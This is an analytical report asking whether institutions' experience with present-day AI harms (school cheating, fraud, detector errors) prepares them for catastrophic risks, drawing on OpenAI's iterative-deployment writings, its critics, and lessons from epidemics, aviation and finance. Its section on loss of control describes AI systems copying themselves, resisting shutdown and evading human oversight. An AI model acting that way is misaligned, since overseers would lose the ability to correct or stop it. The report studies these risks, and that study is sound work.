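# Whether Adapting to Present-Day AI Harms Prepares Institutions for Catastrophic Risks

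## What is claimed, and how it can be tested

Iterative deployment means releasing successively more capable AI systems so that developers and society can learn from each one before the next arrives. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has defended this practice since 2023 as the best route to very powerful AI. Part of its argument is that schools, courts, regulators and businesses learn how to handle the dangers of later systems from the problems of today's.

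Institutions have had practice dealing with AI harms since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Teachers have faced essays written by machines, banks have faced cloned voices, and judges have heard cases about chatbots and the distressed people who confided in them. Present-day harms are those that AI already causes, at a scale institutions can absorb. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or irreversible damage. The question is whether there is carry-over, meaning that institutions can use a capacity built for one kind of harm against another kind.

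Releasing AI models gradually gives people time, but how much that helps depends on what they do with it. If several years of handling homework disputes and fraud cases have left governments better able to stop an engineered epidemic, those years count as preparation. Otherwise, the world is less ready than the time elapsed would suggest, and the models are more dangerous than when the period began.

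### OpenAI's case for learning by release

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI gave two arguments for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The first was that developers should learn from experience, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. OpenAI therefore preferred to release weaker systems, watch what happened and correct course, to minimise what it called "one shot to get it right" scenarios. The second was that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules, and to decide what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits, for instance if release empowered malicious actors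 or sped up an unsafe race.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* made the reasoning more explicit in 2025. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment, so it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If the series is continuous, each system provides evidence about the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI also sorted AI failures into human misuse, misaligned AI (systems whose behaviour departs from human values or instructions) and societal disruption, and it placed the risks of each on a scale from those already present to the "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". This view more or less assumes carry-over, because if scams and catastrophes lie on one scale, experience with scams ought to be of some use in dealing with catastrophes. However,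 OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

OpenAI's most concrete evidence comes from its own limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI observed failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured, and it paused access. It then turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, gave users more control, and restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the episode had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The episode is a good example of learning through use, but it shows learning only by the developer, which could watch the model closely and switch it off. It is not evidence that school boards or courts, which can do neither, learn too.

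OpenAI has mostly used analogies to explain what society should do. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, defines AI resilience as the organisations, systems and individuals that a society could put in place to anticipate, withstand, adapt to and recover from disruptions that AI causes. It compares AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies introduced seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. The comparison suits present-day harms, because car crashes are frequent, kill a few people at a time and leave engineers and legislators able to study them. An engineered pandemic would not provide a similar series of small, frequent events to learn from.

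OpenAI's tone changed during 2026. In August, according to its *Pacing our model development*, the company paused reinforcement learning, a training method that uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run of such training on hold so that safeguards could stay ahead of capabilities. In September its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), warned in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that time was running out to set durable safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting, and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. One can read this as the 2023 condition taking effect. It is also an admission that use alone had not produced the necessary institutions. *Democratic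 governance of frontier AI*, a commentary by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's proposals for public oversight, came to a similar view. It found that the proposals depend on measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessor bodies, most of which do not yet exist.

### The case against

Critics doubt the doctrine on three grounds: its pace, the content of its lessons, and what happens if a failure is final.

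When OpenAI published its 2023 statement, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that the company's argument does not support moving at full speed. A developer that accepted this argument would release one system, then wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned all they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought society had not even partly adapted to any of them.

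OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to Alexander's ladder. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the proposal would require safeguards before each step up. But Alexander's condition was that society had adapted to a model, which is different from the model having safeguards.

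The worry about content is that institutions have mostly learned about cheating, fraud and misinformation. Alexander made a similar point about researchers while guessing at the arguments behind OpenAI's strategy. In this argument, someone who studied industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about controlling advanced AI. Someone who studies how to stop a language model from saying bad words cannot yet study how to stop an AGI from inventing superweapons, and can only hope that some of the insights carry over. The argument was meant to support racing ahead now and saving the slow, careful period for later, when the systems are worth studying. This defence of rapid development assumes that early lessons are of little use later, while the defence of iterative deployment assumes that they are fairly useful, so a company cannot fully rely on both.

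The argument from finality appears in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which replies to OpenAI's 2025 page. The response was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, but it presents its author's views and not those of the whole institute. It first discusses the word "continuous", which in forecasting means that progress follows the trend one would have drawn from past data, not that progress is slow. OpenAI expected AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and to leave it more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. Predicting a change of that size does not make it easier to manage.

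The author argues that scientific honesty does not oblige anyone to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone. OpenAI hopes to use more capable AI to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend. As AI gets closer to being able to solve that problem, it also gets closer to being able to cause a global catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels of capability are, or whether they differ at all. If OpenAI has misjudged them, its strategy is lethal. The author therefore places the burden of proof on the company that builds the system.

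This is a strong argument if the first serious failure is also the last, but the reply does not settle whether it would be. Alexander, again on OpenAI's behalf, sketched an alternative in which a stronger AI does something frightening but limited, such as killing a few people with a drone, and governments respond in earnest. Such a warning helps if it comes five years before the real danger, but may not if it comes five months before. Alexander remained sceptical because the plan needs companies and governments to behave well at the critical moment. People may also become habituated, growing less alarmed after repeated exposure to harms that proved manageable.

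OpenAI has conceded part of the critics' case. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) contrasts two schools of thought. In one, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, society has a chance to adapt, and conventional policy should work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known statement of that position, and recommends resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at unprecedented speed. If society cannot adapt to it in the normal way, OpenAI wrote, "we should also not expect typical regulation to be able to do much either." The company would then look to work closely with national governments and their safety institutes, particularly on bioterrorism and on AI that improves itself. It still wanted a resilience effort modelled on cybersecurity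 in both cases. The remaining dispute is over how much of the capacity built while AI develops at ordinary speed would still be usable if it developed much faster.

### Loss of control and AI-assisted weapons

Two dangers account for most of the catastrophic risk at issue, and they work differently.

Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or reverse. It could happen quickly, for example if systems copy themselves and resist shutdown, or slowly, without anyone acting maliciously. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a slow path in which companies, governments and armies come to rely on AI on cost-benefit grounds, because it seems to decide faster or better than people. The systems' records become too complex for humans to check, so institutions bring in AI auditors as well. Eventually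 AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale, and no human can oversee them. If the systems' goals are incompatible with human ones, the result could be an existential catastrophe.

A model that helps someone build a weapon may be working exactly as its user wishes. The fear is that AI supplies knowledge or skill that used to be scarce, so that a small group can do what once took a state or a team of specialists. Making a biological weapon takes expertise, equipment and materials, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* proposes to make all three harder for malicious actors to get. A capable model mainly makes the expertise easier to get. Attacks on computer systems that run power grids or hospitals raise a similar concern, and there the model can do more of the work itself by finding and exploiting software flaws.

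### How a society adapts

Bernardi and colleagues also give the most careful account of what adapting to AI would involve. They define adaptation as reducing the damage from AI capabilities, taking the capabilities and their spread as given. They distinguish it from attempts to change which capabilities exist or who gets them, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. They want more adaptation partly because falling costs let more organisations build capable models, which makes control at the source harder. In 2020 the computing for GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later the company Mosaic said it offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

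Adaptation, as they describe it, is a cycle with three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that AI creates or worsens. The information can come from before a system is built (reports on large training runs), before its release (tests for dangerous capabilities), from its use, or from incidents.
2. Find possible responses and weigh them. A response may make the harmful use harder (avoidance), stop the use from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy).
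3. Carry out the chosen responses and measure whether they work, then begin again.

Scammers can use AI to tailor fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can hide its employees' contact details, train employees to spot the emails, and plant misleading documents on its servers so that a thief gains less. It can count successful attacks before and after taking these measures, and adjust them. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient when it has a strong capacity to run this cycle.

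The cycle works well for frauds because there are many of them, but it can be slow. Decades passed between a wide understanding of the dangers of smoking and effective measures against it. Bernardi and colleagues expect advanced AI to be particularly hard to adapt to, since it may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and some pathways to harm may do permanent damage if they go unchecked even for a time. For a manipulated election they suggest, as an extreme remedy, holding it again, as Germany and Malawi have done. For loss of control they suggest that government agencies strip harmful AI decision-makers of their power, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. That remedy works only while the agencies are still more powerful than the AI systems, which loss of control puts in doubt, so nearly all the work against the worst cases has to happen before the harm.

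Adapting to present-day AI harms can build capacity that is specific to one harm or capacity that is general. Software that detects cloned voices, for example, is no use for detecting a pathogen. A legal power to demand a developer's internal records is at least potentially general, as are staff who can interpret a model's safety tests and a phone line that is staffed at night. Years of adaptation may produce a lot of one kind of capacity and very little of the other, and counting new rules and tools will not show which kind has grown.

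### Four tests

Even general capacity may fail when the harm has not happened yet. The tests below set out what an institution would need to complete the whole cycle before the harm occurs. They were made for this report to compare very different institutions, and no published framework supplies them.

1. Can the institution see the danger before harm occurs?
2. May it lawfully act before harm occurs?
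3. Does it have people able to judge the danger?
4. Can it act in time?

The answers cannot be added into a single score, because an agency with superb experts but no legal power to act would understand a disaster without being able to respond to it.

To see how the tests work, suppose a consumer regulator has become very good at policing chatbot advertising. It runs a busy complaints website, its lawyers have won several cases against companies that oversold their products, and a typical case takes fourteen months. Then an engineer at an AI company calls to say that a model may be helping a customer grow a dangerous virus.

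The regulator usually learns of problems through complaints, but a virus that does not exist yet has harmed no one who could complain, so the regulator knows of this case only because the engineer chose to call. Its statute covers misleading claims, and a model that gives a customer accurate instructions has not misled anyone, so the regulator probably cannot order the company to do anything. Its lawyers cannot tell whether the conversation describes a step towards a weapon or a student's coursework. That takes a virologist, perhaps one with a security clearance. Fourteen months is also too slow for something that may take weeks.

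So the regulator fails three of the tests and passes the first only by luck. Its years of advertising cases still help, though. The engineer knew whom to call, and the regulator's staff know how to ask the company to preserve its records and which of its managers will answer the phone. If they also know which police unit and which public health laboratory to call, they can pass the warning on within the hour. A legislature could make this far more dependable, at little cost and without anyone at the regulator having to learn virology, by requiring AI companies to report such cases and giving the regulator a permanent line to the laboratory.

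## What other fields show about small emergencies and large ones

The regulator in that example is imaginary, and no AI catastrophe has yet tested anyone's preparations. Other fields have longer records. Fire services, health ministries, airlines and bank supervisors all handle frequent small emergencies and occasional very large ones, so researchers can study whether practice on the small ones helped with the large ones.

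### Routine emergencies and crises

Arnold Howitt and Herman "Dutch" Leonard, who have taught emergency managers at the Harvard Kennedy School, distinguish routine emergencies from crises. A routine emergency is a kind that responders have met before and planned for, while a crisis is so new that existing plans do not fit it. Even a large emergency can be routine. American agencies fight thousands of wildfires a year, some of them huge. Tom LoBianco, who described Howitt and Leonard's work for the school's Center for Public Leadership, counts most of these fires as routine because the agencies have the crews, equipment and experience to fight them.

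An emergency can be new in three ways. It may be far larger than anyone planned for, like the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. It may be of an unprecedented kind, like COVID-19, which spread partly because health officials at first mistook it for a more familiar sort of outbreak. Or several emergencies may arrive together, as when the 2011 earthquake in Japan caused a tsunami, which caused the nuclear accident at Fukushima. Howitt (2012), in *Catastrophic Disasters*, added that novelty depends on the responder. A disaster that is new to one city may be familiar to another, which can then help.

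Routine emergencies and crises call for different leadership. In a routine emergency, the person in charge has usually handled many like it and gives orders that others have practised carrying out. In a crisis, nobody is an expert on the whole problem, and the usual response may make things worse. Leaders have to consult widely, improvise, and accept that they will make mistakes. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the American response involved about 50 federal agencies and governors and local officials in five states. The State Department took part in case oil reached Cuba, and the Food and Drug Administration decided when fishing could resume. Howitt recommends a flat, consultative structure while people work out what is happening, and a more hierarchical one once they know what to do.

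Some crises are sudden, but others grow out of routine emergencies, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did. Howitt considers these especially hard to spot. The organisation has already sent people who are good at handling the routine version of the problem. They tend to explain away signs that something is different, and changing course may damage their careers. This is a problem for iterative deployment, which is meant to make change gradual. If AI dangers do grow gradually, a crisis may begin as what looks like another fraud case or software fault, and the first people to see it may mistake it for the hundreds of similar cases they have already closed.

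By Howitt's estimate, routine emergencies make up at least 98 per cent of what response organisations do, so they prepare by assessing known dangers, writing plans, rehearsing them, and drawing lessons from the last event. Robert Kaplan, Leonard and Anette Mikes made a related point about companies in *The Risks You Can't Foresee* (2020). Ordinary risk management starts from a list of things that could go wrong. Managers estimate how likely and how costly each one is, and make someone responsible for controlling it. A risk that nobody has imagined never gets onto the list, and one that seems very unlikely may be listed but not funded. Several ordinary breakdowns may also combine in a way that none of the people responsible is watching for. Kaplan, Leonard and Mikes therefore want companies to have people who look for anomalies, and a team that can meet at short notice and has the authority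 to respond.

Routine practice can still be very useful. Howitt notes that preparations prompted by SARS and bird flu greatly helped with the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. That pandemic was a much easier test than COVID-19, though, and Howitt thinks such preparation is not enough for a true crisis.

### Past epidemics and COVID-19

SARS, a respiratory disease, spread from southern China in 2002–03 and killed almost 800 people. A close relative of the SARS virus causes COVID-19, so experience with the smaller emergency should be especially likely to help with the larger one.

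Experience of SARS seems to have made people pay attention to COVID-19 sooner. Ru, Yang and Zou (2021), in *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that people in countries with SARS infections in 2003 searched Google more intensively for information about COVID-19 in late January 2020, during the first known outbreak in Wuhan. A working-paper version of the study also reported that governments without SARS experience were significantly slower to bring in containment measures. Countries differ in many other ways, but Xun Li and co-workers found a similar pattern among cities within China, which share a national government. Cities that had suffered from SARS and had stronger migration ties to Wuhan became aware of the outbreak earlier and stayed aware longer, though the ties to Wuhan may explain part of that.

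It is harder to establish whether this saved lives. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared up to 99 countries week by week from late January to the end of 2020, before vaccination could have much effect on the figures. It estimated how each week's confirmed cases and deaths varied with about 20 existing characteristics of the countries, such as population, median age and hospital beds, and then averaged the weekly results. Other things being equal, countries with more SARS cases in 2002–03 had fewer COVID-19 cases and deaths. Only population and tourism accounted for more of the differences in case numbers than SARS experience did.

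Chang and colleagues call this a correlation, and there are good reasons for caution. At least three quarters of the countries had no SARS cases, so the result depends on a small group. Apart from Canada, the places with the most cases were in East and South-East Asia, and they share other features that could have helped, such as the habit of wearing masks. The same analysis linked happiness and democracy to worse outcomes, so its correlations can't be taken directly as policy advice.

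Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19*, compared 80 countries and found no such benefit. In their regression, countries that had previously had cases of SARS, MERS, Zika or Ebola lost more years of life to COVID-19 per 100,000 people by early January 2021. But the study recorded experience only as yes or no, and 58 per cent of the countries qualified, including the United Kingdom, Spain and Sweden. A country that had treated a few infected travellers counted the same as one that had fought an epidemic for months. Chang and colleagues used the number of past cases, which is closer to what most people mean by experience, so the two results may not conflict. Chen and colleagues also concluded that a fast response worked well whether or not a country had faced an epidemic before. If so, past epidemics would have helped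 mainly by making governments respond faster.

Individual countries give a better idea of what governments kept. MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, appeared in Saudi Arabia in 2012 and spread through hospitals in Jeddah and Riyadh in 2014 and 2015. According to *Cancer care during the COVID-19 pandemic*, an article about Saudi hospitals, MERS led Saudi Arabia to set up a command and control centre, a disease-control agency and a national health laboratory. All three existed when COVID-19 arrived. The country had reported only 525 COVID-19 deaths by the start of June 2020, although its young population probably helped. South Korea also had a serious MERS outbreak in 2015. *Learning from the past*, a survey of spine surgeons in many countries, notes that South Korea and China already had policies for rapidly approving tests for a new disease. South Korea tested widely, isolated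 cases and avoided a prolonged national lockdown.

*A framework for measuring timeliness in the outbreak response path* compares the SARS, MERS and COVID-19 epidemics, and shows that developing diagnostic tests and confirming cases in the laboratory clearly got faster over time, while finding the animals that had carried the viruses did not clearly get faster. A plausible reason is that laboratories run tests every day, whereas searches for an animal source are rare and need doctors and vets to cooperate.

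Ebola spreads mainly through contact with the body fluids of people who are visibly ill, while COVID-19 spread through the air, often from people without symptoms. Hanson-DeFusco, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Systems analysis of the effects of the 2014-16 Ebola crisis*, reviewed 803 sources to see which governments had changed their health systems after the West African Ebola epidemic, and how they responded to COVID-19. Of 234 countries and territories without Ebola cases, 164 had adapted anyway, often following recommendations from the World Health Organization (WHO). By early March 2020, 161 of them had used those changes against COVID-19.

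The effects were smaller. Hanson-DeFusco and colleagues used a 100-point index of how strict each government's COVID-19 rules were. At the end of March 2020, governments that had put Ebola reforms to use averaged 75.35, and those with no documented reforms averaged 72.75. The confidence intervals overlap, at about 73 to 78 with reforms and about 65 to 80 without them. Cases and deaths per million over 2020 did not differ significantly. Hanson-DeFusco and colleagues attribute this to COVID-19 overwhelming most national systems, which fits Howitt and Leonard's point about scale. The reforms may still have helped, because countries with better health systems also count more of their cases and deaths, which could hide a real benefit. In addition, a document that describes a reform does not show that the new laboratory or trained team existed.

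Liberia and Sierra Leone, neighbours that both suffered terribly from Ebola, make a more informative comparison. In Liberia, President George Weah's government quickly activated the protocols that his rival Ellen Johnson Sirleaf had introduced. In Sierra Leone, many of the Ebola measures disappeared after a change of government in 2018, and in late March 2020 the country scored only 46.3 on the same index of strictness. Nobody can say how many deaths this caused, because Sierra Leone tested hardly anyone.

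### The dispute over the Global Health Security Index

Another approach is to score a country's capacity directly, wherever it came from. The Global Health Security Index does this for 195 countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published it in October 2019, a few weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19. It scores each country out of 100, based on its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, its health system, its compliance with international norms, and its "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and both went on to have high death tolls from COVID-19.

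*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) was among the first studies to compare the index with countries' Covid-19 outcomes. How soon a country found its first case depended mostly on how much air travel connected it to the outbreak in China, and its index score added little to the prediction. The score also did not predict deaths per million by July 2020, but age did. Each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher. Several other early studies found that countries rated as better prepared had more deaths.

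That has some ordinary explanations. Rich countries tend to score well, but they also have older populations, count their deaths more fully, and caught the virus earlier. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, studied 85 countries and concluded that the puzzle was largely an artefact of such differences and of overly simple analyses.

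The date of the analysis also matters a great deal. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed 20 European countries. In mid-2020, the correlation between a country's score and its reported COVID-19 death rate was +0.52 (on a scale from −1 to +1), meaning that countries with higher scores tended to report higher death rates. The correlation had vanished by the end of that year, and by the end of 2021 it was −0.71, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to report lower death rates. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later.

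Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues later corrected for the missing deaths in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024). They found that official counts to the end of 2021 had captured about 75 per cent of estimated COVID-19 deaths in high-income countries, but only 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. When they used reported deaths, better-prepared countries appeared to do slightly worse. The link disappeared when they corrected for missing deaths and reversed when they also corrected for age. A preparedness score 10 per cent higher was then associated with a death rate 15.7 per cent lower over the first 100 days.

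An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), used excess deaths in 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. Excess deaths are deaths beyond the number expected in normal times. To adjust for age, the researchers calculated the ratio of each country's excess deaths to the number of people who would have died there if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The correlation between the index and the excess death rate was +0.11 before this adjustment, too weak to distinguish from chance, and −0.39 after it. When they also adjusted for national income, a score five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

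The GHS Index website presented this as evidence that preparedness goes with lower mortality. NTI, one of the organisations behind the index, also employed some of the study's researchers. That is no reason to dismiss the study, but its main finding depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) and could not reproduce the result with those from WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Where a country records few of its deaths, any estimate comes largely from a statistical model, so the choice of model can change the result.

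*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used IHME's figures for 177 countries, corrected for under-reporting and age, and adjusted for many more background factors, including altitude and body weight. It still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust predicted infection rates better than preparedness did. If the relationship were causal, raising trust between people in every country to at least the Danish level would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40 per cent.

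*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the index may largely separate richer countries from poorer ones. In its data on 59 countries from 2020 to 2024, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. The 2023 study contains a similar hint. Government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the age-adjusted death ratio, whereas the correlations for rehearsing response plans (−0.12) and emergency response operations (−0.03) were not distinguishable from chance.

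These results give some support to the case for general resilience, since well-run countries seem to have lost fewer people. They are much weaker evidence on whether a country can become well run by practising on small outbreaks. Comparing countries also cannot show how many people a particular country would have saved by raising its score. Goldschmidt points out that a preparedness score can describe what a government is able to do, but predicting deaths also requires forecasting what it will choose to do.

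### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and, by luck, narrowly missed the same mountain. This near miss revealed most of what the TWA crew needed to know. United warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

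The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on warnings of this kind. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator, which can punish them, generally waives penalties when people promptly report unintentional violations. The system is useful because small incidents and crashes often share causes. For example, a chart-reading mistake that a pilot corrects on a clear night may cause a fatal crash on a cloudy one.

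However, airlines learn more from some incidents than from others. Using American data from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016) that airlines became safer after accidents, whether their own or other companies'. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear warning signs, which fits experiments on how people interpret near misses. Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan, in *Learning from Complexity* (2002), found that airlines learned more when their earlier accidents and incidents had varied causes. When the events are similar, it is easy to blame the pilot and look no further. By the same logic, an institution that has handled thousands of nearly identical AI scams may have learned less than one would expect from so many cases.

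Big failures seem to teach more lasting lessons than lucky escapes do. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones and forgot the lessons from failures more slowly. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and struck one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, and shuttles kept flying. Three months later, foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return and killed its crew of seven. NASA stopped the flights and made large changes only after the loss of Columbia.

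Even aviation struggles when a hazard is new. In October 2018, software that Boeing had added to its 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose of a Lion Air plane down. The crew switched off the motor responsible and landed safely, but their written report did not mention switching it off. The next day the same plane crashed with another crew, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia within five months.

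### A rescue that did not prevent the next crisis

Financial authorities had a clear warning ten years before the crisis of 2008. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund, had borrowed more than $25 for each dollar of its own. When Russia defaulted on its debts in August 1998, markets moved against the fund and it lost most of its capital within weeks. Its failure threatened the large banks that had traded with it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had no legal authority over the fund, so it called the banks to a meeting, and 14 firms agreed to put about $3.6 billion into the fund.

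Banks did learn to watch hedge funds more closely. When another large fund, Amaranth, lost about $6 billion in 2006, other firms absorbed the shock and nobody had to organise a rescue. But investment banks and insurers shared features that had made LTCM dangerous, such as heavy borrowing and a mass of private derivative contracts. In 1999 a working group of American regulators recommended better disclosure and tighter control of borrowing, but a year later Congress passed a law that left most privately traded derivatives largely unregulated. Lehman Brothers had been one of the 14 firms that paid to rescue LTCM, and its collapse in September 2008 turned a year of financial trouble into a global crisis.

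Individual banks do not seem to have learned much either. *This Time Is the Same* (2012), by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz, examines how American banks performed in both crises. The banks that suffered most in 1998 did worse again the next time and were more likely to fail, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the experience had made them more careful. Banks that relied on short-term funding, borrowed heavily and grew fast tended to do badly in both crises, having survived 1998 without changing the way they made money.

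### When experience carried over

Four conditions help to explain why earlier experience was useful in some of these cases and not in others: a similar hazard, shared causes, retained staff, and powers ready for use. They come from a small number of cases, and nobody has tested them as a set. They help to judge whether an institution is likely to have learned anything from practice on smaller harms, whereas the four tests assess what it can do now.

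The evidence that experience carries over from one emergency to another is strongest where the hazards were similar, as with SARS and COVID-19. Some of the best preparation for an AI catastrophe may therefore be work unrelated to AI. If someone used a model to design a virus, laboratories and health ministries that had fought natural epidemics would have much more relevant experience than people who had spent years on deepfakes.

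Shared causes matter even when two events look different. A hedge fund and an investment bank can both fail because they have borrowed too much. After 1998, banks became better at handling a crisis that looked like LTCM's, but authorities did not fix the same weaknesses elsewhere. Investigators would learn little from a voice-cloning scam about why an AI system might resist human control. They could learn much more from an AI agent that ignores a minor instruction, if it does so for the same reason that a more capable agent might evade shutdown. They would have to find the cause to know, since two agents can misbehave in the same way for different reasons.

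Institutions also have to retain their experience until the next emergency. After a change of president, Liberia kept its experience, but Sierra Leone lost much of its own. The Saudi government built its lessons into permanent bodies with their own duties, which can keep staff and procedures in place when attention moves elsewhere. A temporary task force may learn just as much, but its members return to their old jobs after the emergency.

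People who know what to do may still lack the authority to do it. South Korea had a way to approve tests quickly before it needed one. The New York Fed could only use persuasion in 1998, and in 2008 American authorities still had no proper legal process for winding up a failing investment bank. Congress created one in 2010, two years after Lehman collapsed.

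## How schools responded to chatbots

Schools should be among the institutions that learn most easily from living with AI. Teachers see the harm quickly because they mark the essays. Any one assignment has moderate stakes, and a head teacher who makes a bad rule in September can replace it in January. If schools have struggled even under these conditions, there is less reason to expect much from institutions that face rare, hidden or irreversible harms.

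### The first bans

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on its school networks within two weeks of the chatbot's release in November 2022. New York City, the largest school system in the United States, followed in January 2023. Officials worried about cheating and wrong answers. Despite the blocks, students could still use ChatGPT on their phones and at home. New York dropped its ban in May 2023, when the schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote that the city, in its initial caution, had overlooked the technology's potential. Los Angeles launched its own student chatbot, called Ed, in March 2024. The start-up that built Ed ran short of money within about three months, and the district withdrew the chatbot.

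Almost nobody had yet measured how chatbots affected learning, so districts had little evidence for either banning them or reversing the bans. In terms of the cycle that Bernardi and colleagues describe, the districts chose a response before assessing the risk. That is forgivable in the first months of a new technology, but it matters more whether they assessed the risk later.

### How detectors work, and whom they accuse

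Many teachers turned to detection software instead. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker was already common in schools and universities, added a detector for AI-written text in April 2023.

A plagiarism checker compares an essay with a database and shows the teacher the passage that the student copied. A chatbot's essay usually has no original to find, so a detector has to judge from the writing itself. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) describes the main methods. Some detectors measure perplexity, which is how surprising the words of a text are to a language model. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity, while human writing is more uneven. Other detectors are classifiers, which developers train on large collections of human and AI essays until they can tell the two apart. Often nobody knows which features these classifiers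 rely on. A third method is watermarking, where the developer slightly biases the chatbot's choice of words so that software can recognise the pattern later. Watermarks need the developer's cooperation, and modest paraphrasing can erase them.

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that detectors give a teacher a score but nothing to check it against. How much a teacher should trust the score depends on the detector's error rates and on how many students cheat.

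Suppose that 1,000 students hand in an essay, and 100 of them had a chatbot write it. If a detector catches 90 per cent of the AI essays and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the honest ones, it will flag 90 cheats and 36 honest students, so about 29 per cent of the flagged students will be innocent. If only 20 students had cheated, the same detector would flag 18 cheats and about 39 honest students, so more than two thirds of those flagged would be innocent. A lower false-positive rate reduces this share. With 100 cheats and a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent, only about 5 per cent of the flagged students would be innocent.

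Vanderbilt University made a similar calculation in 2023 and switched off Turnitin's AI detector. It had put 75,000 papers through Turnitin the year before, so even the 1 per cent error rate the company claimed could have meant about 750 false accusations. OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector that summer because it was too inaccurate.

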